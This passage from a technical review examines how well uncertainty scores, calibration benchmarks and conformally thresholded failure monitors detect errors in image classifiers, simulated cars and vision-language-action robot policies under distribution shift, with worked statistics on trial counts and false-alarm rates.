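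These tests contained no shift, but the objection applies to the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, which applied temperature scaling only to the single network. Some of the differences between the other methods may therefore reflect their initial confidence rather than their response to the shift. The ensembles' advantage is not entirely due to this, because Roschewitz and colleagues later found it with every correction they tried. Results without scaling are still useful to someone who plans to use the network that way, and a temperature fitted to familiar data can worsen calibration after a shift, so the fairest comparison reports both scaled and unscaled results.

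Ashukha and colleagues also object to comparing different networks by their AUROC for error detection, because the networks make different errors. Suppose network A makes 100 errors, and its confidence is distributed the same way on them as on its correct predictions, so its AUROC is 0.5. Network B makes the same 100 errors with the same confidence, plus another 100 that all have lower confidence than any correct prediction. Its AUROC is 0.75, although it makes twice as many errors and is never safer than A, however many predictions a user rejects. The objection also applies to the error-detection AUROCs that Postels and colleagues reported, since dropout, SNGP and DUQ each change the network. It does not apply to detecting unfamiliar images, because every network is tested on the same ones.

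### Testing failure detection directly

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use a measure that reflects both how many errors a network makes and how well it flags them. They discard predictions from the least to the most confident, record the error rate among the rest at every stage, and average these rates. On unshifted CIFAR-100, an added network trained to estimate whether predictions are right had a higher AUROC than dropout. But dropout had the lower average error rate, 6.7% compared with 7.3%, because it also made the classifier more accurate.

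Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on six datasets, with corruptions, natural shifts and new classes. The table gives the average error rate for a pretrained vision transformer with two scores, the ordinary softmax confidence and the distance between an image's features and those of the training classes. Every prediction for an image from a new class counts as an error.

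| Test data | Softmax confidence | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera locations | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Objects of new subtypes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Tissue from another hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10 classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with other new classes | 20.8% | 18.5% |

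When the classes were familiar, the best or nearly the best score was softmax confidence, either from a single run or averaged over dropout runs. Feature distance helped only with new classes, and only sometimes. Dropout was not a safe default. With the vision transformer, its average error rate on tissue from another hospital was 30.4%, almost five times that of plain softmax, although results on this dataset varied widely between runs. Jaeger and colleagues also found that measures meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty worked no better under shift than measures of aleatoric uncertainty.

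Rounding can make softmax confidence less useful for ranking predictions. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, gaps of 20 and 30 between two raw scores both give a confidence of exactly 1, so the order of the two predictions is lost. On unshifted CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's AUROC was 0.95 with 64-bit arithmetic, 0.86 with 32-bit and 0.69 with 16-bit. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature before the softmax reduces the problem. A comparison that skips this step can make a new method look better than softmax when the difference comes from rounding.

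The study did not include deep ensembles. Its measure also averages over all thresholds, whereas a robot has to use one that an engineer set in advance. The test by Band and colleagues has a similar limitation. It measures accuracy on the scans that remain after the most uncertain 10%, 20% or any other share go to a doctor. Finding the most uncertain 10% requires all the scans at once, but a robot doesn't have all its inputs at once. A method could do well on this test even if a threshold chosen before the shift would flag almost nothing afterwards, as happened with the tissue images in the study by Gustafsson and colleagues.

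### From synthetic to natural shifts

The results of two large studies appear to conflict on whether performance on synthetic corruptions predicts performance in natural conditions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks and found that synthetic corruptions were a poor predictor. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene and concluded that synthetic corruptions were a reliable guide.

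The studies measured different things. Networks that do well on one test set tend to do well on others, so Taori and colleagues removed this effect. For each network, they calculated how far its accuracy on shifted photographs exceeded the level expected from its accuracy on ordinary ones. If networks with 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically reach 68% after a shift, one that reaches 71% has an extra robustness of 3 points. Extra robustness under synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with extra robustness on ImageNet-V2. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the networks' overall performance, without removing the effect of general quality, and obtained 0.76. Synthetic corruptions can therefore help an engineer find a generally good network, but they provide little evidence that a technique for resisting corruption will also work on natural shifts.

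Individual corruptions varied widely in how well they predicted performance in real conditions. In the street scenes, the correlation between a synthetic condition and its real counterpart was 0.87 for snow but 0.35 for fog. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between altered brightness and real night scenes was 0.27. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also reports that some selections of corruptions are much more predictive than others.

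These correlations all concern accuracy rather than calibration. The most direct evidence on calibration comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who tested energy-based and density-aware corrections on natural shifts and did not confirm the lead these methods had on synthetic corruptions. Results on small standard datasets can also fail to carry over. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, found that some Bayesian methods that did well on such datasets did worse than simpler ones on eye scans. The advantage of ensembles over single image classifiers has carried over better, appearing on both corrupted photographs and several natural shifts.

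An average over corruptions can also hide poor calibration on the one that matters most for a particular use. Suppose a method has an ECE of 0.05 on 14 types of corruption and 0.45 on fog, while another has 0.10 on all 15. The first method has the better average, 0.077, but it would be a poor choice for a foggy harbour. Agnihotri and colleagues also recorded each network's worst result across the 15 corruptions, which predicted performance in real conditions slightly better than the average did.

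### Missing evidence and disputed labels

Corruption benchmarks mostly test images that are degraded, for example by noise, but still contain enough information for a person to recognize the object. A better network could give the right answer on these images with high confidence. The benchmarks less often test cases where the information is missing, such as when a van hides a pedestrian. No network can recover that information from the image, so the only correct response is lower confidence.

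Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, removed frames from videos to test the effect of missing evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about the videos. The confidence in the table is the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
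|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, from the whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% | 4.7 |
| 6, from the whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% | 6.3 |
| 6, from the first half | 77.3% | 86.1% | 8.8 |
| 6, from the second half | 78.7% | 87.2% | 8.5 |

Confidence hardly changed when half the video was missing. Ortiz argues that it should have fallen much further because two thirds of the frames were gone, but calibration only requires confidence to fall as far as accuracy, and many questions were evidently answerable from six frames. Overconfidence grew by at most about 4 points. When the frames came from the whole video, a threshold on the model's verbally stated confidence worked well. Cutting the number of frames to six reduced the share of questions it accepted from 64% to 54%, and about 9% of the accepted answers were wrong in both cases. A harder test would use questions that depend on the missing frames.

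Benchmarks also usually assume that every input has one correct label. Suppose a test set contains blurry figures, and 60% of people label each one a pedestrian while 40% label it a cyclist. If the benchmark keeps only the majority label, a network that answers "pedestrian" with 99% confidence is right every time and appears well calibrated. Its answer would match a randomly chosen person's label 60% of the time.

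*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of human answers. The difference in Brier score was at most 0.003 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which had about 51 answers each. It was between 0.045 and 0.134 for sentence pairs, which had 100 judgements each on whether one sentence follows from the other. Disagreement about labels may not explain the whole difference. For the smallest language model on one set of sentences, the temperature fitted to human answers also reduced the ECE against the majority label, from 0.241 to 0.041. This suggests that the single-label temperature was fitted to easier sentences, so part of the difference would come from ordinary distribution shift.

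### From still images to closed-loop control

A robot's errors tend to come in runs because consecutive camera frames are similar. Suppose two robots are each wrong on 1% of frames, but one makes isolated errors and the other makes errors that last for 20 frames. Both can also have the same ECE, yet a rule that acts only on predictions that persist for three frames would remove the isolated errors and almost none of the long ones.

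Runs of errors also reduce the amount of evidence in a recording. If a test contains n frames, with k from each drive, and the errors on any two frames from the same drive have a correlation r, a standard formula for the number of independent frames that would be equally informative about the error rate is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

With 100 frames from each of ten drives and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same drive, the 1,000 frames provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. However, Taori and colleagues found that small changes between similar frames could change the predicted label, when they tested networks on the worst frame among 20 neighbours that looked alike to people.

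A second difference is that a robot's actions determine what it sees next. Suppose a steering network learned from recordings of a skilled driver and is wrong on 0.1% of new frames from the same driver. On its own, it makes a first error that takes the car towards the edge of the road, where the skilled driver never went. In the worst case, the network is wrong on every frame after that. Over 1,000 frames, the test on recorded images predicts one error on average, but the expected number is

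$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\bigl(1-0.999^t\bigr) \approx 368.$$

Real controllers often recover, so this is a worst case. It shows that a network can be accurate and calibrated on recorded images and still fail when it controls the car, even in the same weather and on the same road. A fallback also changes the robot's later inputs. Slowing down may give it a clearer view, and stopping late may leave it somewhere unfamiliar. These effects appear only in tests where the robot acts on its own predictions.

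### How many trials a robot needs

Such tests require many trials. If a robot fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To support a ceiling of 1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The robot needs 299 trials without a failure. If it fails once, it needs 473 trials in total, provided the engineers had planned for that possibility. A ceiling of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

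The result holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. If 15 of the 300 trials took place in fog, the absence of failures supports an upper bound of only about 18% on the failure rate in fog. Supporting a 1% bound for each of ten kinds of weather would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Frames from one drive are not independent, so they cannot be counted as separate trials.

Testing the trigger can take even longer, because engineers can check whether it catches failures only when the robot would otherwise fail. To support a claim that it catches at least 90% of failures, they need 29 such cases without a miss. If the robot would fail in 2% of trials, that takes about 1,450 trials.

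### What the benchmarks establish

Benchmarks are much better at refuting a general claim of calibration than at supporting one, because one clear failure is enough to refute it. In the 2026 rerun of the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ensemble's ECE rose under the strongest corruptions, and sampling error with 15 groups and 10,000 photographs could explain only about a tenth of that rise. The loss of calibration is therefore real, and the failures on natural shifts show that it is not limited to artificial images.

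The evidence also supports choosing an ensemble over a single network of the same design for image classification under shift, if the robot has enough computing power. It does not support a fixed ranking of methods that differ by only a point or two. For error detection, plain softmax confidence is a strong baseline, and an engineer has little reason to adopt a more complicated score that has not beaten it on a similar shift. Benchmarks can narrow the choice of methods, but showing that the robot's failure rate is acceptable requires trials of the complete system in the conditions where it will work.

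## 2020 to 2026: uncertainty-triggered fallback in cars and robots

A fallback trigger has to predict a failure early enough to prevent it. Researchers first tested such triggers in simulated cars, and later in robot arms controlled by large pretrained models. Most tests compare an uncertainty score with what happened next, such as a crash or a dropped bowl. The outcome matters because a robot can often recover from a wrong prediction on a single image.

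### Simulated cars and road scenes

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) studied networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands. They used the networks' uncertainty to predict crashes up to five seconds in advance. The most promising measure was mutual information, the disagreement term in the entropy formula for ensembles.

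Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, compared three Bayesian methods in a driving simulator. They also estimated the probability that a Bayesian controller keeps the car safe for a limited time in a given scenario. One way to estimate such a probability is to draw many sets of weights, simulate a drive with each and count the safe drives. By a standard bound, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ if the number of drives n satisfies

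$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Simulating 738 drives is enough to keep the error to at most 5 percentage points with 95% probability. This bound covers only the error from simulating a limited number of drives. It does not account for errors that arise when the approximate posterior is too narrow or the simulated road differs from the real one.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble to choose the car's path as well as to detect unfamiliar scenes. Each member learns from an expert driver's recordings how likely the expert would be to follow a path y in a scene x. The cautious version of the method picks the path with the best worst-case score:

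$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; \min_k \; \log q_k(y \mid x),$$

where $q_k$ is the likelihood according to member k. Suppose three members give one path log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −6, and another path −3, −3 and −4. The average favours the first path, but the cautious rule picks the second because no member considers it very unlikely. If the members disagree too much about the best path, the car can ask the expert for help.

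The method recovered from some of the shifts in unfamiliar simulated scenes, including roundabouts and hills. Like any ensemble, it does not protect against a mistake that all its members share.

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested perception networks for driving systems. They cut single objects, such as cars and traffic signs, out of footage from American cities and trained networks to name each object and locate it within the crop. The shifted test sets included 1,517 crops from Germany, 2,000 from Canadian drives in bad weather, and simulated rain and fog at two strengths. Another 438 crops showed unusual members of familiar classes, such as concrete mixers and seated people. Heavy simulated rain could push classification accuracy below 80% and the average location error above 10 pixels, in crops 256 pixels wide. Heavy rain harmed classification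 more than location, while heavy fog harmed location more.

One study compared an ensemble of five networks with Monte Carlo dropout in different layers, averaging the dropout predictions over 20 runs. Dropout in the best layers performed nearly as well as the ensemble and used less memory. But the best layers depended on the shift, and an engineer has to choose them before knowing what conditions the car will meet. Dropout worked better in the feature-extraction layers in rain, and in the last layers in fog or with unusual objects.

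The training data contained 1,896 crops in rain, or 7.5% of the total, but only 36 in fog. The rain test therefore intensified a condition that was partly familiar to the model, while fog was almost entirely new to it. Diet and colleagues also removed objects less than 30 pixels wide and most partly hidden ones, which are among the hardest for a car. No car acted on the predictions, so the study shows how the inputs to a fallback trigger degrade in bad weather but not how many accidents the trigger would prevent.

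### Disagreement between two robot policies

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into robot actions. Many recent VLAs plan a short series of movements by flow matching. They start from random numbers and change them in small steps until they form a plausible plan. If $x_s$ is the unfinished plan, o is the observation, and s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), then each step of size δ is

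$$x_{s+\delta} = x_s + \delta\, v_s(x_s, o),$$

where v is a velocity that the network has learned to compute. Different starting noise leads to different plans. The spread of these plans is an unreliable measure of epistemic uncertainty, because a robot that can reach around a cup on either side should produce both routes even if it knows the task well.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, therefore compare two policies. Both start from the same pretrained model, and the team fine-tunes each one on the same data in a different random order. The score, called velocity-field disagreement, takes four steps:

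1. Draw starting noise and let the first policy develop it into a plan.
2. At several points along the way, compute the velocity that each policy gives for the same unfinished plan.
3. Square the difference between the two velocities and multiply it by s/(1 − s).
4. Add up the results, weighted by step size, and average them over several draws of starting noise.

If both policies have learned both routes around the cup equally well, their velocities are the same and the score is zero. The weight in step 3 comes from a theorem. For exact velocity fields $u^1$ and $u^2$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of finished plans is

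$$\mathrm{KL}(p^1\,\|\,p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; E_{x_s\sim p^1_s}\bigl[\lVert u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\rVert^2\bigr]\,ds.$$

The weight is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at s = 0.9. With ten steps and a constant difference in velocity, the last step contributes nearly half of the total. This fits a result from Römer and colleagues, who reduced the comparison from four points to one and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy.

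The paper describes the disagreement score as well calibrated, but uses the term to mean that the score has a strong rank correlation with task success. It averages the score over the opening scenes of each task and compares it with how often the robot succeeded. The correlation between disagreement and failure was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three different policies, higher than for any other score tested. This is evidence that the score ranks tasks well by risk of failure, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a disagreement of 0.3 means a 10% or a 60% chance of failure.

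### Detecting failures during a task

The main test of failure detection under shift used ten long household tasks in a simulator. In the original scenes, the policy succeeded in 79% of runs. That rate fell to 64% with rearranged objects, 60% with different lighting, 55% with new backgrounds, 39% with a different starting position of the arm, 37% with sensor noise and 34% with a moved camera. It fell to 6% with reworded instructions, and the team excluded those runs because they included too few successes to test for false alarms.

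Römer and colleagues set each threshold using successful runs in the original scenes. They then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes passed. A rule that always raises an alarm scores 50%. Over three test settings, disagreement between two copies of the policy scored 72%, 8 percentage points above the next best score. It passed 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unusual observations. In one setting, a simulated pushing task with no shift, disagreement flagged only 38% of failures, so a policy can fail often in familiar scenes without its copies disagreeing much.

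The table shows the two settings with a shift. On the real robot, the team added new objects to the background. "Novelty" is the better of the two detectors of unusual observations, and "action spread" is the entropy of the plans from a single policy. The last two columns follow from the overall failure rates of 51% in simulation and 44% on the real robot.

| Setting and score | Failures flagged | Successes passed | Runs without an alarm | Failure rate in runs without an alarm |
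|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, disagreement | 92% | 66% | 36% | 11% |
| Simulation, novelty | 99% | 37% | 19% | 3% |
| Simulation, action spread | 75% | 75% | 50% | 26% |
| Real robot, disagreement | 60% | 87% | 66% | 27% |
| Real robot, novelty | 90% | 49% | 32% | 14% |
| Real robot, action spread | 22% | 85% | 82% | 42% |

On the real robot, action spread was almost useless, since runs without an alarm failed nearly as often as runs in general. At the rates in the table, disagreement misses about 27 of the test's 67 failures and raises false alarms on about 11 of its 85 successes, while novelty misses about 7 failures and raises about 43 false alarms. If a missed failure is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a needless stop, novelty is the better choice at these thresholds, despite its lower balanced accuracy. A lower threshold for disagreement would also catch more failures, but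 the team reports only one threshold.

Results also varied between tasks. When the robot had to put a Lego brick in a drawer, disagreement flagged only 30% of failures, while novelty flagged 72%. Disagreement also raised its alarms later, and a late alarm may come after the robot has knocked something over. Over the three real tasks, its average alarm for a failed run came about halfway through the duration of the longest run, compared with 14% of the way through for novelty.

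Using more policies improved detection on the real robot but took more time. The policy alone needs 170 milliseconds to produce a plan. Computing the score with two policies added 89 milliseconds and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.73. With four, it added 251 milliseconds and reached 0.78. The robot carried out 15 movements at 15 per second before it planned again, so even the four-policy version would fit into the one second between plans. A faster version replaced the second policy with a copy of the first with randomly perturbed weights. It added 29 milliseconds and reached 0.68.

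### What a threshold fitted on successful runs guarantees

Many robot monitors set the threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs, which are easier and safer to collect than failures. They apply the split conformal procedure to the highest score in each successful run instead of to prediction errors, so α becomes the tolerated share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm. In a new run, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

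With 50 successful runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 49th smallest of these highest scores. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the earlier ones, it has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs. With ten runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the highest of the ten values, and there is an 11% chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 20%.

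The guarantee does not limit the share of failures that the monitor misses, because the procedure uses no failed runs. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of runs would satisfy the same guarantee in any conditions, but would miss 95% of failures. In their real-robot test, Römer and colleagues aimed for false alarms in about 10% of successful runs and got 13%, but the monitor missed 40% of failures.

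The limit on false alarms can also fail after a shift. In the altered simulated scenes, disagreement flagged 34% of successful runs instead of 10%, and 46% with a moved camera. A shift could also lower the scores, which would make false alarms rarer but let more failures go unnoticed.

Lee and Har (2026) state this limit explicitly in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their guarantee covers only successful runs in the original conditions, and they treat performance under shift as an empirical question. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) are similarly careful in *SentryVLA*, which uses conformal prediction differently. Their system samples several plans and estimates an upper bound on how far each deviates from what an expert would do. The bound holds with the stated probability for one randomly sampled plan in calibration conditions.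 But the robot carries out the plan with the lowest estimate, which can favour plans whose deviation the system has underestimated, so the same probability need not apply to the chosen plan.

### Moving a threshold to new scenes

Lee and Har tested whether a threshold can move to new conditions without adjustment. Their method needs no second trained policy. It adds small random changes to some of the weights of a VLA, keeps the starting noise fixed, and measures how much the planned movements vary between five versions of the network, including the original. For a weight matrix W with d inputs, a changed version is

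$$W' = W + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,A B^{\top},$$

where A and B are thin matrices of random numbers and σ sets the strength of the change. Because A and B are thin, they take much less memory than a full random matrix.

Each threshold was fitted on 50 successful runs in ordinary simulated scenes and kept fixed for scenes with moved objects, new surroundings or objects that looked different. Over 12 sets of 500 runs each, balanced accuracy averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.91, so an engineer could not predict from the average alone how the monitor would do in a particular set.

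The method's average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.814 for variation between plans sampled from the unchanged network and 0.843 for action spread. It beat sampled plans in all 12 sets, which supports the idea that changing the weights measures something that changing the noise does not. But action spread ranked runs better than the new method in six sets. The same kind of score had been almost useless in Römer and colleagues' tests on a real robot, so success in one group of tests is weak evidence of success in another.

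In the set where familiar objects had a new appearance, action spread still ranked runs well, but its threshold failed. Its AUROC was 0.848, while its balanced accuracy was only 0.537, barely better than chance. If A is the AUROC, geometry guarantees that some threshold reaches a balanced accuracy of at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{2}},$$

which is 0.72 in this case. The score therefore contained enough information for a much better trigger.

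The strength σ did not transfer well either. Lee and Har chose 0.6 for the simulated tests. On a real arm that put a cup into a box, the best value was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC fell to 0.40, which is worse than chance. The method requires no further training of the network, but finding the better value took 30 labelled runs on the new robot, ten of them failures.

They then changed the cup from green to black and kept the threshold. Over 30 successes and 20 failures, the method had a balanced accuracy of 0.825. A novelty detector scored 0.908, but a difference of that size is equivalent to about three of the 20 failures. The test used one simple task and one visible change, so an unusual appearance may have been closely related to failure.

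### Training and calibrating on altered scenes

Engineers can also prepare a monitor for shifts by including altered scenes in its data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this with SAFE, an earlier detector that uses a small network to estimate the risk of failure at each moment from a VLA's internal signals. Unlike the scores above, SAFE is trained on labelled failures. The team added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to both the detector's training data and the runs that set its threshold, then tested it on other changes. On the real robot, these included new objects, new tasks, and different lighting and starting positions.

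The table gives averages over nine settings of α. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures flagged, and 1 is perfect. The area is similar to an AUROC but covers only the false-alarm rates that the nine settings reach, so a value below 0.5 does not necessarily mean worse than chance. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are VLAs.

| Policy and setting | F1, always raise an alarm | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST |
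|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Altered scenes improved the results in every row, although the gain in area for OpenVLA was not statistically significant. The results for π0 on the real robot are still poor. Raising an alarm in every run would have given a higher F1, because about 58% of the runs failed. Raising more alarms can increase F1 when most runs fail, and the area grows when the settings reach higher false-alarm rates, so part of the improvement may come from lower thresholds rather than better recognition of failures.

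The detector generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled a wider range of changes, such as new lighting and textures, than when they used only extra objects and rewording. In one comparison with π0 in simulation, adding rewording to visual changes gave the best F1 but reduced the area from 0.469 to 0.282.

A detector trained in simulation also transferred to the real robot after the team set its threshold using real altered scenes. Its F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a detector trained and calibrated only on real runs. The real training set contained fewer than 100 runs, so the larger amount of simulated data may explain the difference. The team acknowledges that its method does not restore the conformal guarantee and may fail on changes unlike those in its data.

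### Warnings at every step

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tried to detect when OpenVLA was about to fail. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced its success rate on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. A linear classifier then learned to distinguish the last steps before a failure from much earlier ones, using the signals in one of the network's 32 main layers.

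Within failed runs, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.972. Disagreement between OpenVLA's actions for slightly altered copies of the image had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance. Moving the image around instead of covering part of it lowered the same classifier's AUROC to 0.689. The classifier could not be tested on a change of colour because OpenVLA never failed under that change.

The figure of 0.972 is probably too optimistic, since the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. The classifier may also have learned to recognize how far a run had progressed. The steps before a failure tend to come late in a run, especially when the run fails by timing out, so elapsed time alone could separate many of them from earlier steps.

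In unaltered runs, 5% of steps exceeded the monitor's threshold, and the monitor issued an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some of these may have been correct, as OpenVLA often failed without any alteration. But even a low error rate per step can produce several false warnings over a long task. If each of 300 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false warning, a run would have three on average, and only 5% of runs would have none. A threshold based on the highest score in each run avoids this problem in familiar conditions because it limits false warnings per run.

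### Imperfect scores and independent checks

An imperfect score can still be useful. In the altered simulation, 51% of all runs failed, compared with 11% of the runs in which disagreement triggered no alarm. If the robot can easily pause and ask for help, this difference may justify interrupting a third of the runs that would have succeeded. Kahn and colleagues' 2017 system similarly used uncertainty, but to slow a robot down rather than stop it.

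When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of runs, and its monitor flags 60% of failures and 13% of successes, as disagreement did on the real robot. In 1,000 runs, it flags 6 of the 10 failures and about 129 of the 990 successes, so only about one alarm in 22 is correct. Even if every handover prevented the failure, the monitor would be worthwhile only if preventing a failure did more than 21 times as much good as a needless handover did harm. People who receive so many false alarms may also begin to ignore them. Römer and colleagues, like Lee and Har, scored recorded runs, so their results do not show how often a handover would have prevented the failure.

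The main argument for independent checks is that a score computed from a policy can share the policy's errors. For example, two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may both fail to detect a transparent glass. The novelty detectors in these studies are not fully independent either, because they use the policy's internal signals. A force limit, a distance sensor that stops the arm, or a check that the gripper is holding something can work even when the policy has misinterpreted the image.

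*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a dissertation by Agia (2026), develops monitors that run alongside a policy. One checks for inconsistencies between successive plans, and another uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing. The second can catch a robot that consistently repeats the wrong movement, which the first would miss. But it also depends on the camera, so fog or a dirty lens could make both the monitor and the policy fail.

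If an uncertainty score misses 40% of failures and a second check misses 30%, the two together miss 12% when their misses are unrelated. They still miss 30% if the score also misses every failure that the second check misses. False alarms also add up, so if the two had unrelated false alarm rates of 13% and 10%, they would interrupt about 22% of successful runs. An independent check is therefore most valuable when it covers a specific danger and rarely interrupts normal work. One example is a force limit that stops an arm before it can crush a hand. A designer should not rely on the uncertainty score at all for such a danger, because there is no guaranteed limit on how many failures it misses after a shift. The score can still prevent broken bowls and wasted time by slowing the robot or calling for help earlier than the force limit would.
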